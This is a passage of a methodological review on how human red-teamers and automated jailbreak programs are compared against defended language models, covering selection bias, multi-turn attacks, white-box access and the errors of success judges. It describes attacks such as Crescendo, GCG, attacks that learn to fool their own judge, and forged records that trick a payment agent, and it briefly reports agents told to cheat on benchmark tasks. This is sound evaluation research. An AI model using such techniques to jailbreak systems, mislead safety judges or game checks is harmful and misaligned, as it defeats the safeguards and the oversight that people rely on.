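Automated attacks go through a similar selection. Researchers try several designs and settings, publish the one that worked, and usually leave out the failures. Suppose a team tests 20 settings of an attack on the same 50 requests, and each setting has a true success rate of 50%. If chance affected each setting independently, the best would score about 63% on average. Publishing that figure would overstate the attack's success rate by 13 points, even though no one misreported a result. Real settings tend to succeed and fail on the same requests, which makes the exaggeration smaller.

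The tool that Dheekonda and colleagues present offers more than 45 attack algorithms and more than 450 ways of transforming a prompt, or over 20,000 pairings of an algorithm with a transformation. An operator can tell the tool to switch attacks or to concentrate on targets where an attack partly succeeded, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. The case study reports a success rate of about 85% on Meta's Llama Scout for one algorithm combined with selected transformations. If the operators chose that combination after seeing what worked on Llama Scout, the rate would probably be lower on a model they hadn't tried.

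The remedy is to choose the settings on one set of requests and measure success on another. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red describes a test that comes close to this. GPT-Red was the last and strongest of a series of attackers that OpenAI trained over six months, but OpenAI tested it on competition scenarios it had not trained on. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of those scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Because the scenarios were new, selection among earlier versions is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

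The two sides were still selected very differently. GPT-Red is the strongest attacker a leading developer could produce with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, while the competition's entrants were volunteers who could leave a scenario whenever they liked. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people or hours the 13% is based on, so a scenario that hardly anyone attempted may count against people in the same way as one that a hundred people tried and failed.

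## Number of turns and access to the model

A person talking to a chatbot can begin with a harmless question, see how the model responds and work toward a forbidden one. Most automated attacks in 2024 had to succeed with a single message. That year, Li and colleagues at Scale AI compared human red-teamers, who could send several messages, with six automated attacks limited to one. The red-teamers succeeded far more often, and later studies make it possible to guess how much of the difference came from the extra messages.

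### The HarmBench experiment

The targets were four defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. RR (representation rerouting) is the Circuit Breakers defense described earlier. LAT (latent adversarial training) makes the model more robust to disturbances in its internal activations. DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. CYGNET, a proprietary model from Gray Swan, detects and interrupts harmful content.

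The researchers used 240 target behaviors from HarmBench. For each behavior on each defense, a red-teamer had 30 minutes in a chat window, with any number of turns and a choice of three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). If the red-teamer got only a partial answer, a second person made a new attempt without seeing the first. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, a third person tried. The paper describes no second attempt after an outright failure, so behaviors that the first red-teamer failed to elicit at all may have had only one attacker.

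Li and colleagues ran the six programs at HarmBench's default settings against the three open defenses. They did not run them on CYGNET, which is closed, and instead quoted the rates in its developers' paper.

| Defense | Human red-teamers | Any of the six programs | Best single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
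| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' paper) | 0% (developers' paper) |

The third column gives the rate pooled across programs instead of people, which Li and colleagues label "Pass@6" on Scale AI's website. Pooling made little difference on RR and LAT. On DERTA, the pooled rate was nearly double that of the best single program, which cut the human lead from 53 points to 20.

The CYGNET row is the weakest, since the developers may have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The developers also reported 0% for "Manual" attacks, presumably a fixed set of jailbreaks that people had written earlier. If so, human prompts did as badly as automated ones when nobody could adapt them to the target, and the Scale AI team did better because it could react to the target.

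### Grading in a different order

Li and colleagues graded the automated attacks and the human red-teamers in opposite orders. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o judged every response first, and people then reviewed those it had called harmful. For the red-teamers, people reviewed first and GPT-4o made the final judgment. In both cases an attack counted as a success only if a person and GPT-4o both judged the response harmful, so the order alone could not change the count.

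The procedures differed in other ways that could have affected the comparison. When a reviewer rejected a red-teamer's claim, someone else tried the behavior again, and the paper describes no such second attempt for a program. But each human jailbreak needed approval from two people, the red-teamer who produced it and a reviewer, while an automated jailbreak needed approval from only one. GPT-4o also rejected some of the human jailbreaks that people had approved. It accepted 88.4% of those approved on RR, so without this filter the human success rate on RR would have been about 58%. Li and colleagues therefore call their human rates conservative.

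Nobody routinely reviewed the automated responses that GPT-4o called harmless. The researchers checked a random 100 of them and found no successes, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, about 115 of the roughly 3,860 such responses would be missed successes. Even if each involved a different behavior, the combined automated rate would rise by only about 16 points per defense, too little to close the gaps of 43 and 65 points on RR and LAT.

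Converted back into counts, the six programs' published success rates on the three open defenses add up to exactly 464 successes. According to the appendix, 464 is also the number of automated responses that GPT-4o flagged before human review, and reviewers rejected many of those. Either the table gives the rates before human review, in which case the programs did worse than it suggests, or the appendix describes the 464 wrongly.

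### Everything else that differed

Li and colleagues warn that their results "should not be viewed as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks". The table lists their reasons and some others.

| Condition | Red-teamers | Programs | Side it probably favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Any number | One | Red-teamers |
| Temperature | Choice of three | No choice | Red-teamers |
| Limit | 30 minutes per person | Default number of steps | Unclear |
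| Extra attackers | Only after a partial or rejected success | All six programs on every behavior | Programs |
| Model internals | None | Weights and gradients for two of the six | Programs |
| Adjustment to the defense | Learned by experience | None | Red-teamers |
| Human approval | Two people | One person | Programs |

The paper's survey of red-teamers shows how much they adjusted to each defense. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain terms came up, so one person worked out which words triggered it and started over with substitutes. Another had relied on a trick against CYGNET, found that it almost never worked on LAT, and developed a different one. The same people attacked each defense on many behaviors, and what they learned on one behavior carried over to the next. They could also fork a conversation by returning to an earlier point and continuing differently, so they didn't always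 lose their progress after a refusal.

### Whether the red-teamers needed several turns

Of the successful human submissions, 91.6% took more than one turn. Li and colleagues write that these submissions "required" multiple turns, but the figure can't show that, because a person whose first message fails will naturally type a second one in the same window. If the fourth message works, the success counts as multi-turn, whether or not that message would have worked on its own.

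The remaining 8.4% are fewer than 60 successes, or about 6% of the 960 scenarios. People restricted to single messages would presumably have succeeded at least that often, and at most about as often as they did in conversations. That range is too wide to be of much use, and Li and colleagues suggest that future work restrict red-teamers to one turn.

*M2S* (2025) rewrites each of the Scale AI conversations published by Li and colleagues as a single prompt, and reports that the rewritten attacks were as effective as the originals and often more so. The conversation was therefore often unnecessary for delivering an attack, but the red-teamer may still have needed it to find one, since every conversation in the collection had already succeeded and its author had learned from the model's replies during it.

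Splitting a jailbreak across several turns can change how often it succeeds. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tested single-turn and multi-turn versions of a set of jailbreaks and found that their success rates differed even though the content was equivalent.

A much larger replay suggests that the benefit may be concentrated in a few kinds of attack. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make a payment agent send money to someone it shouldn't. He replayed them on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, once with the attacker's whole sequence of messages and once with only the last. A program checked whether the money had moved, so no judge's opinion was involved. (His company makes a payment check that the paper also tests, but these figures come from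 runs without it.)

On the three levels of the contest where the agent could pay only approved recipients, the last message alone produced 10 forbidden payments in 39,324 replays, and the full sequence produced 130 in 37,518. However, 111 of those 130 came from 103 attacks in eight sessions, and all 103 used a forged record to convince the model that the recipient had already passed a check. Without those attacks, the full sequence produced 19 forbidden payments and the last message alone produced 9. Even this small difference is hard to interpret, because an attacker allowed only one message would have put the whole story into it instead of sending just the last message of a conversation.

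### Programs that hold a conversation

Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack from Microsoft, because its code wasn't available. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and refers back to the model's own answers as it moves toward the forbidden request. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft ran it against the RR model, making 20 attacks on each of ten requests. Each attack could take up to ten turns and return to an earlier point up to ten times. According to the scoring model, 54.2% of the attacks succeeded. The Scale AI red-teamers had succeeded on 51.7% of their behaviors against the same defense.

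The two numbers are close partly by luck. Microsoft's researchers chose their own ten requests and counted attacks rather than behaviors, and they say the scoring model's results didn't always match their own idea of a success. But the six single-turn programs had managed 8.3% between them, and only a very lenient scorer could account for a difference that large. On this defense, at least, a multi-turn program seems to have done about as well as multi-turn human attackers.

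To find the reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell harmful responses from harmless ones in single-turn exchanges. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then applied them to the final, harmful reply of a Crescendo conversation. The more of the preceding conversation was in the model's context, the smaller the share of that reply the classifiers marked as harmful, usually with a sharp drop when the history grew from one exchange to two. The makers of RR had trained it on single-turn examples, which the reply no longer resembled. This is an advantage of conversation that repeating a single message wouldn't provide.

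The content of the conversation matters more than the alternation between speakers. When the researchers pasted an entire conversation into one user message, the activations were nearly the same and the attack generally still worked. They don't consider this a practical jailbreak, because the attacker would also have to write the model's side of the conversation.

More turns can also make a program worse. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker model to elicit 574 kinds of harmful output from five open models, using either one message or two. On four of the models, the one-message version succeeded between 59.5% and 96.0% of the time and the two-message version between 17.6% and 33.2%. On the fifth, an older Mistral model, the two versions did about equally well. In a separate test on a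 task unrelated to jailbreaking, success fell again when the attacker had three messages. The researchers suspect that it is hard to determine during training which message earned the reward, and that the attacker begins training with a tendency to ask directly. People already know how to hold a conversation, so being allowed several turns probably helps them more than it helps a program like this one.

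### Conversation or extra tries

A multi-turn conversation gives the attacker several chances to get a harmful reply. The 537 successful conversations that Li and colleagues published (including some from their biosecurity experiment) contain 2,912 prompts, an average of 5.4 each. GPT-4o judged every reply and flagged the whole conversation if any reply was harmful, so a five-turn conversation was in part five attempts at getting one.

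*SEMA-Auto* (2026) describes two ways to count attempts. If the judge reads only the last reply, the whole conversation is one attempt, which *SEMA-Auto* treats as a fair match for a single-turn attack. Otherwise each turn is an attempt, with a separate label because the turns depend on one another. The choice can account for much of an apparent advantage. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success for a five-turn automated attack and 35% for a single turn. If the single-turn attack had one try at each request, and each request had the same 35% chance, five independent tries would succeed 88% of the time. Real requests vary in difficulty, which would lower that figure by an unknown amount, so the benefit of conversation could be anything from nothing to most of the 51-point gap.

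The same doubt applies to *MultiBreak* (2026), which finds that multi-turn prompts outperform single-turn ones and that the gap widens as turns increase. Each kind of prompt got one attempt per request, but a six-turn attempt sends six messages. The multi-turn conversations had also apparently worked on some model already, since *MultiBreak* sorts them by how many turns a successful jailbreak took. The single-turn prompts, which another program wrote for the same requests, may not have passed any such test.

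Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested five multi-turn attacks in a generous setting and a strict one. In the generous setting, each attack ran as designed, with up to 50 messages to the target. In the strict setting, all five were limited to ten messages, with three retries per turn, and could not start over. Zhang and colleagues also replaced each attack's own judge with a rule that three judges must agree. The table gives the results on GPT-5 for 159 HarmBench behaviors.

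| Attack | Generous limit, own judge | Strict limit, own judge | Strict limit, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo had the lowest rate under the original conditions and the second highest under the common ones. Changing the message limit barely affected Crescendo's rate but lowered Chain of Attack's by 35 points. The judges, covered in the next section, account for the rest of the change. A human team that "beat multi-turn attacks" in 2025 might therefore have beaten one of these programs allowed 50 messages, or a different one allowed ten.

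### Weights, probabilities and other access

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker can read the model's weights (its internal parameters) and compute gradients from them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text and read the replies. Many real cases fall in between. For example, a provider's programming interface (API) may let users see output probabilities or rewrite the model's earlier replies, which a chat window doesn't allow.

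| Access | What it makes possible | Side it usually favors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Calculating which changes of wording bring the forbidden reply closer | Programs |
| Output probabilities | Measuring progress even when every reply is a refusal | Programs |
| Editing earlier replies | Making the model appear to have agreed already | Either, though programs can do it at scale |
| Seeing the full reply after a failure | Working out what went wrong | People, and programs built on language models |
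| Knowing which defense is in place | Choosing an attack that avoids it | Whoever can use a description |

People can't do much with gradients or long lists of probabilities, so giving both sides the same white-box access in effect gives it only to the programs. In Scale AI's tests, that access did not make the programs reliably successful. GCG had the weights and gradients of RR and LAT and broke 2.9% of behaviors on each. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply, broke 5.4% and 5.8% without that access. On DERTA, GCG was the best of the six automated attacks. CYGNET's developers reported a success rate of 7.9% when they let an attack alter the numerical form of the prompt inside the model, which no ordinary user can do. Human red-teamers, who could only type prompts, reached 70.4% on CYGNET.

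The CYGNET test also measured how much human red-teamers gained from being able to continue a conversation after the model's safety mechanism triggered. The public chat page ends the conversation at that point, but the red-teamers used the API, which let them continue. They broke 169 of the 240 behaviors without triggering the mechanism and another 17 after triggering it. Li and colleagues published a success rate of 70.4%, which excludes those 17, to match what a user of the chat page could do. Including them would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

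People and programs can learn different amounts from a failed attempt, which is easy to overlook because both always seem to get some feedback. A person who sees gibberish halfway through a reply learns roughly which word caused it. A program that records only success or failure learns only that the attempt failed, and one that asks another model to score the reply gets a number that may be wrong. Contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues could follow the agent's reasoning, which gave them more feedback than most attackers of a commercial product would get. In the study by Wallace and colleagues, feedback from the target let GPT-5.5 beat people instead of tying with them.

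Knowledge of the defense has favored human red-teamers in some studies and automated attacks in others. The Scale AI red-teamers spent hours finding out how each defense behaved, while the six programs used the same settings against every defense. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack was given full information about MELON in some runs, but the contestants didn't know whether any defense was present. GCG couldn't have used a written description of MELON unless an engineer had read it and changed what GCG optimizes.

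### The two-by-two design

Li and colleagues compared human red-teamers who had several turns with automated algorithms that had one. Both the type of attacker and the number of turns changed, so the difference in results can't be attributed to either one alone. Separating the two effects requires four groups, with humans and algorithms each tested with one turn and with several. The table gives the known results for RR.

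| | One turn | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | H₁: not measured | Hₘ: 51.7% |
| **Programs** | A₁: 8.3% | Aₘ: 54.2% (Microsoft's requests and scorer) |

Comparing the cells within a row shows what conversation is worth to that kind of attacker. Comparing them within a column shows which attacker does better under the same rules. The published gap, Hₘ − A₁, is the diagonal, and there are two ways to split it:

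- Hₘ − A₁ = (Hₘ − Aₘ) + (Aₘ − A₁)
- Hₘ − A₁ = (Hₘ − H₁) + (H₁ − A₁)

If we take Microsoft's figure at face value, the first line gives −2.5 + 45.9 = 43.4, so giving the programs only one turn would account for slightly more than the whole human lead on RR. The second line requires H₁, which nobody has measured. If it were 20%, conversation would add 32 points for people and 46 for programs, and people would beat programs by 12 points in single messages but roughly tie with them in conversation. When the benefit of turns differs this way between people and programs, there is no single "effect of turns" to subtract, so a study has to report all four cells.

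Attackers in the one-turn cells should be able to send as many messages as attackers in the multi-turn cells, say 50, and remember all the replies, while the target starts fresh with each message. Otherwise, the one-turn groups would also lose the chance to learn from failure, which would confound the comparison. Each attacker has to write for the condition it's in, since cutting a finished conversation down to its last line puts the one-turn side at a disadvantage, as in the payment replays. Researchers would also have to assign people to the two human cells at random and give nobody the same behavior twice, because someone who has already elicited a behavior in conversation knows what to put in a single message.

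## Who decides that an attack succeeded

When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree instead of relying on each attack's own judge, Foot-in-the-Door fell from first to last among the five attacks in their strict test on GPT-5. Comparisons between people and programs are just as sensitive to the judge, because the two tend to draw out different kinds of response and a judge may recognize one kind better than the other.

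### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches a response for phrases typical of refusals and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes a rule with a list of 30 phrases, which also counts an attack as failed if the response is a provider error message or has fewer than ten characters. The rule is free and instant, so the researchers could run it on about 215,000 responses, but it doesn't check whether a response contains anything harmful.

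A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to sort responses into harmful and harmless. The HarmBench classifier, built from Llama 2 13B, is widely used. A general chat model can do the same job without special training if it receives the request, the response and a grading prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for example, GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10, where 1 means a refusal or an irrelevant answer.

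Human reviewers can apply a more complicated definition of success, but they are slow, and judging a technical answer may require an expert.

If the attacker wants an action rather than a text, a program can check the environment to see whether the action happened, as in Uchibeke's payment experiment. Such a check records only the outcome, not how it came about. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes trials in which researchers told AI agents to cheat on command-line tasks. Some agents ignored the instruction and solved the task honestly, and the automatic check passed them anyway. The researchers had revised the tasks to make cheating harder, and the measured benefit of the revisions fell from 22.5 to 18.8 percentage points after a language model filtered out the honest solutions.

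### Refusals, harmful answers and usable answers

A judge's accuracy depends on the definition of success. Asked how to make a poison, a model might comply but write nonsense, give a plausible recipe that doesn't work, or give one that works. If success means not refusing, all three replies count. If it means giving a harmful answer, only the two recipes count, and if the answer must be correct and usable, only the working recipe does.

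*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that a 2024 benchmark called StrongREJECT showed that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates are "empty", because the model doesn't refuse but says little of substance. Later studies found a similar problem in answers that look substantial. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites work by Mei, Yan and their colleagues, who found that a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks contain invented or useless instructions. It also cites a paper by Panfilov and colleagues on models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers that sound harmful enough to fool safety classifiers.

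Even researchers who grade on a scale have to decide where success begins. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had an attacker model hold 15 conversations with three leading models, and scored each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the median score of three judges reached 4, which happened in four of the 15 (27%). Their chart of scores shows that another four reached 3, meaning relevant information without actionable detail, so a threshold of 3 would have raised the success rate to 53%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a similar five-point scale and counts 3 as harmful. Its labelers also ignored whether an answer was correct, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count.

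A strict definition of success probably favors human red-teamers. A person can notice that an answer is vague and ask for more, while a program stops as soon as its judge marks the attack successful. But this advantage depends on knowing the subject. The red-teamers in the biosecurity experiment by Li and colleagues had no technical background, so they would have had trouble telling a working answer from a convincing fake.

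### How judge errors change a success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let α be the true success rate. The judge flags a share TPR of the α that succeeded and a share FPR of the 1 − α that failed, so for single attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues write:

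- expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose that a human team and an algorithm both truly succeed 30% of the time, and the judge recognizes 90% of those successes on both sides. But it also marks 5% of the human team's failed attempts as successes, compared with 25% of the algorithm's, perhaps because the algorithm elicits more responses that begin by complying but don't provide what was requested.

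| Attacker | Real successes flagged | Failures flagged | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 0.9 × 30% = 27% | 0.05 × 70% = 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Algorithm | 0.9 × 30% = 27% | 0.25 × 70% = 17.5% | 44.5% |

The algorithm appears to lead by 14 points, but the judge's errors account for the entire gap. This distortion grows as targets get harder because there are more failed attacks to misclassify as successes. If humans and the algorithm both truly succeeded 5% of the time, the measured rates would be about 9% for humans and 28% for the algorithm.

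A judge that is equally accurate on human and automated attacks can still distort the comparison. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues give for two target systems, the true success rate is 50% on each and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These numbers imply that the judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Most of its mistakes are therefore false alarms on the first system and misses on the second.

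Real judges differ by more than in this example. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* had three experts label 100 responses and compared a keyword rule and the GPT-4 judge with the majority opinion. Both judges missed 13.2% of the harmful responses, but the keyword rule wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones and GPT-4 only 4.8%. With a true success rate of 30%, the formula gives a measured rate of 63% for the keyword rule and 29% for GPT-4. Many of the keyword rule's errors may reflect its looser definition of success, which counts any response that doesn't refuse, even if it doesn't help. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six judges on 200 prompts and responses and found that its rule-based judge agreed with the reference labels only 56% of the time.

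### Different errors for different attacks

Gao ran four judges on 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set, each labeled by three people. He reports each judge's recall (its true positive rate, or TPR) and its precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. The false positive rates and success rates in the table follow from those figures.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Share counted as successful |
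|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a grading prompt | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a grading prompt | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a grading prompt | 6% | 1% | 3% |

The responses were the same in every row. A study that scored its human attacks with the classifier and its automated attacks with the 7B chat model could therefore report a 45-point human lead even if the attackers did equally well. The three chat models are small, though, and Gao didn't tune the grading prompt, so stronger models may do much better. The classifier had an easy test, because HarmBench built this set to validate it.

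Judges' error rates also depend on how the attack works. Mei and colleagues found that common judges score hallucinated answers as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that attacks which confuse a model with strings of nonsense, as GCG does, may produce more hallucinated answers and so more false successes. In the study of generation exploitation, the judge flagged responses that contained only placeholder tokens until Huang and colleagues filtered them out. Errors also vary by target. Two judges often mistook a habitual safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

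These errors would mostly favor programs, but others could lower human red-teamers' scores. When Gao added harmless wording around otherwise unchanged harmful answers, each of the three chat models reversed its verdict on between 57% and 100% of the responses it had correctly flagged. The HarmBench classifier reversed 3.4%. Two kinds of wording presented the content as fiction or education, which are popular disguises in handwritten jailbreaks. If the target's reply keeps up the disguise, a chat model acting as judge may miss a real human success. Nobody has measured how often this happens in comparisons between humans and programs.

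*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on 6,642 human-labeled responses, covering several kinds of automated attack. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for the larger Gemma 27B. The set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would score 50%. These figures don't show how accurate judges are on ordinary transcripts, because the set included only responses that another judge had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

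### Tool and annotators in one contest

In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, teams built programs that tried to get coding assistants to write malicious or vulnerable code. Two kinds of judge credited successes: a static analysis tool, which scans code for problems without running it, and human annotators. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) break down their team's results in the second tournament, where their program held 200 conversations with each of five defended models.

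Against the first model, the tool credited 60 successes and the annotators none. Against the second, the tool credited 25 and the annotators 20. For most models, the two figures add up to about the team's total, so each success seems to appear under only one of the two judges. The annotators' zero therefore doesn't show that they reviewed the tool's 60 successes and rejected them. Across the five models, the tool accounted for more than three-quarters of the credited successes.

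Attacks varied in how much their success rates depended on the tool. Against the fourth model, an attack that asked the assistant to translate code between programming languages succeeded in 76.7% of conversations, and an attack steered by reinforcement learning succeeded in 66.7%. The tool counted nearly nine-tenths of the translation successes but only about half of the reinforcement learning successes. Human attackers' results in such a contest would have depended on which judge their attacks suited.

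Tool results and human judgments sometimes agree. For *RedCoder* (2025), a doctoral student reviewed 20 conversations that Amazon's CodeGuru tool had scanned. In 18 of them, the student's judgment of whether the code was vulnerable matched the tool's result. With so few conversations, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

### False positives over many attempts

The formula above is for one attempt per target behavior. If a behavior counts as broken when any of K attempts succeeds, the judge gets K chances to make a mistake. Suppose every attempt is worthless. The best-of-K formula then gives the chance of at least one false success, with the false positive rate in place of p:

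- Pr[at least one false success] = 1 − (1 − FPR)^K

| FPR | 20 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

A judge that wrongly counts one failed attack in a hundred as a success would seem excellent in most tests. If every attempt fails, a person who makes 20 attempts has an 18% chance of at least one false success, while a program that makes 500 will almost certainly have one. Keeping the program's chance below 5% would require a judge that wrongly counts no more than about one failure in 10,000 as a success.

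The table assumes the same false positive rate on every behavior. If false alarms are concentrated on a few behaviors, the average is lower, for the same reason that uneven values of p lower a best-of-K rate.

Biroli had two judges score the same 12 million responses, 30,000 for each of 400 requests to a small open model. One judge flagged 4.4% of the responses and the other 0.3%. Even the stricter judge found at least one success on all but two requests. When both judges had to agree, 23 requests had no successes. The 21 additional requests without a success may include both false alarms by the stricter judge and real successes that the other one missed. Biroli also shows how to model a fixed false positive rate, which sets a minimum for every request's measured success rate. A request that never works then looks like one that works occasionally, and enough attempts will produce an apparent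 success.

### Programs that search against their own judge

Programs benefit more than people from a judge's mistakes, partly because they make more attempts and partly because many of them use a judge during the attack. These programs keep the responses the judge scores highest and build the next attempts on those. If some of those scores are high by mistake, later attempts move toward whatever misleads the judge. A person reads the reply and usually wants the information itself, so a high score for an empty answer is no reason to continue in that direction. A contestant who sees an automatic verdict after every attempt can also learn what misleads the judge, but much more slowly than a program that receives thousands of scores.

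*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two ways an attack can exploit a judge's errors without its designers intending it. Best-of-N jailbreaking collects false positives by sampling many responses. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, uses the judge's verdicts to decide how to change its string of characters, so it can learn to produce text that the judge gets wrong. In one test, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time when plain GCG had produced them, but only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when GCG-REINFORCE had.

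In the same study, human ratings of harmfulness didn't consistently rise as the attacks progressed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because people rated only flagged responses, and the average rating of those could stay flat even as an attack produced a growing number of harmful responses. The effect on rankings is clearer. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

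Some researchers use one judge both to score responses during an attack and to decide the final result, as *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) does with GPT-4o. The paper applies GPT-4o to every competing attack so that none benefits from a different judge. This makes the standard uniform, but only an attack that has searched for high scores from GPT-4o can exploit its quirks. Each response also keeps its first score, so errors made during the search carry over into the result. The researchers checked some scores by hand and found them consistent with their own judgment. *JailbreakBench*, by contrast, forbids entrants to use its official judge when developing attacks or defenses.

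Horal and colleagues' program used its judges' verdicts to decide which attacks to try more often, so false successes would have led it to use more of its limited number of conversations on attacks that didn't work. For malicious code, they rejected a judge that caught 98.8% of real successes because only 62.5% of the responses it flagged were malicious. They chose one that caught 75% of real successes, and 88.2% of the responses it flagged were malicious.

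### Disagreement among human reviewers

Human labels are the reference for all of these error rates, but people disagree too. In Gao's study, two annotators independently labeled 80 harmful responses that had fooled a judge, and agreed on 75. Gao reviewed the rest and decided that all five were harmful. In two of them, the same harmless wording that fooled the judges had misled one annotator. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 verdicts from their hired labelers and agreed with 95% of them.

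If two reviewers make mistakes independently and equally often, 95% agreement means that each is wrong about 2.6% of the time. That error rate is low enough for checking a few hundred flagged responses, but reviewers who read every attempt would mark some failed attempts as successes. Agreement can also look high because the sample is easy. All 80 of Gao's responses were harmful, so a reviewer who said "harmful" every time would have scored perfectly.

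Judges can disagree on a fine-grained scale and still agree on which attacks succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues used three models as judges, and any two of them gave identical scores only 41% to 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether a refusal was hard or soft, which doesn't affect whether an attack counts as successful, and all three judges agreed on the four jailbreaks. With only 15 conversations, the study can't establish how often such judges would disagree on borderline successes.

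### Using one judge for both sides

Using the same judge for people and programs removes the crudest form of the problem, but as the worked example shows, the judge can still make more mistakes on one side than the other. The judge should also have played no part in the attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* follows this rule. A fast scorer guides the search, then a panel of five models from different companies re-judges each candidate success, which counts only if at least four find the response harmful.

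If each of the five judges wrongly flagged 10% of harmless responses, and did so independently, the panel would wrongly flag only about one in 2,200. But judges trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge's accuracy fell from a little over half to as low as 17% on responses that every other judge had got wrong. That test used older safety classifiers, so a panel of current models might share fewer mistakes. A lenient judge can also make a panel pointless. In an earlier three-judge version of the red-team study's panel, one judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it saw, so the verdict came down to a single vote.

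Low variation between runs doesn't show that a judge is accurate. *LatentBreak* (2025) prefers the HarmBench classifier to GPT-4 partly because the success rates measured with the classifier barely changed over three repeated experiments. A judge that wrongly flags the same kind of response every time would also give stable results.

Blinding the judge to the attacker matters most when the judge is a person, who might expect more from human attacks or have a stake in the result. Reviewers could easily recognize a GCG prompt by its string of nonsense, so they should see the original request and the response but not the attack. The labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* worked this way. Blinding is harder for multi-turn attacks, where the harmful content may be spread over several replies. Reviewers then need to read all the replies, which may reveal what kind of attack produced them.

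### Correcting a measured rate

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

- α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the worked example, this gives 30% for both sides if the formula uses each side's own false positive rate. A single averaged rate of 15% would give 21% for the human team and 39% for the algorithm, widening the false gap from 14 points to 19. The correction also magnifies random error when a judge is poor. For the keyword rule, with a TPR of 86.8% and an FPR of 53.2%, the divisor is about a third, so any uncertainty in the measured rate roughly triples.

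Gao recommends a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision. On his 596 responses, this turns the classifier's 53% into 44%, close to the 45% that people counted. The correction doesn't account for successes that the judge missed, so it doesn't fix the figures for the chat models. Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so applying one study's precision to another is risky. If the true success rate were 5% and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would report 20%. Multiplying by the precision from the 596 responses would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

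Human review of a random sample avoids both problems if it includes responses that the judge did not flag. The researchers estimate what share of each group is really harmful and add the two groups up:

- α = (share flagged × harmful share of flagged sample) + (share not flagged × harmful share of unflagged sample)

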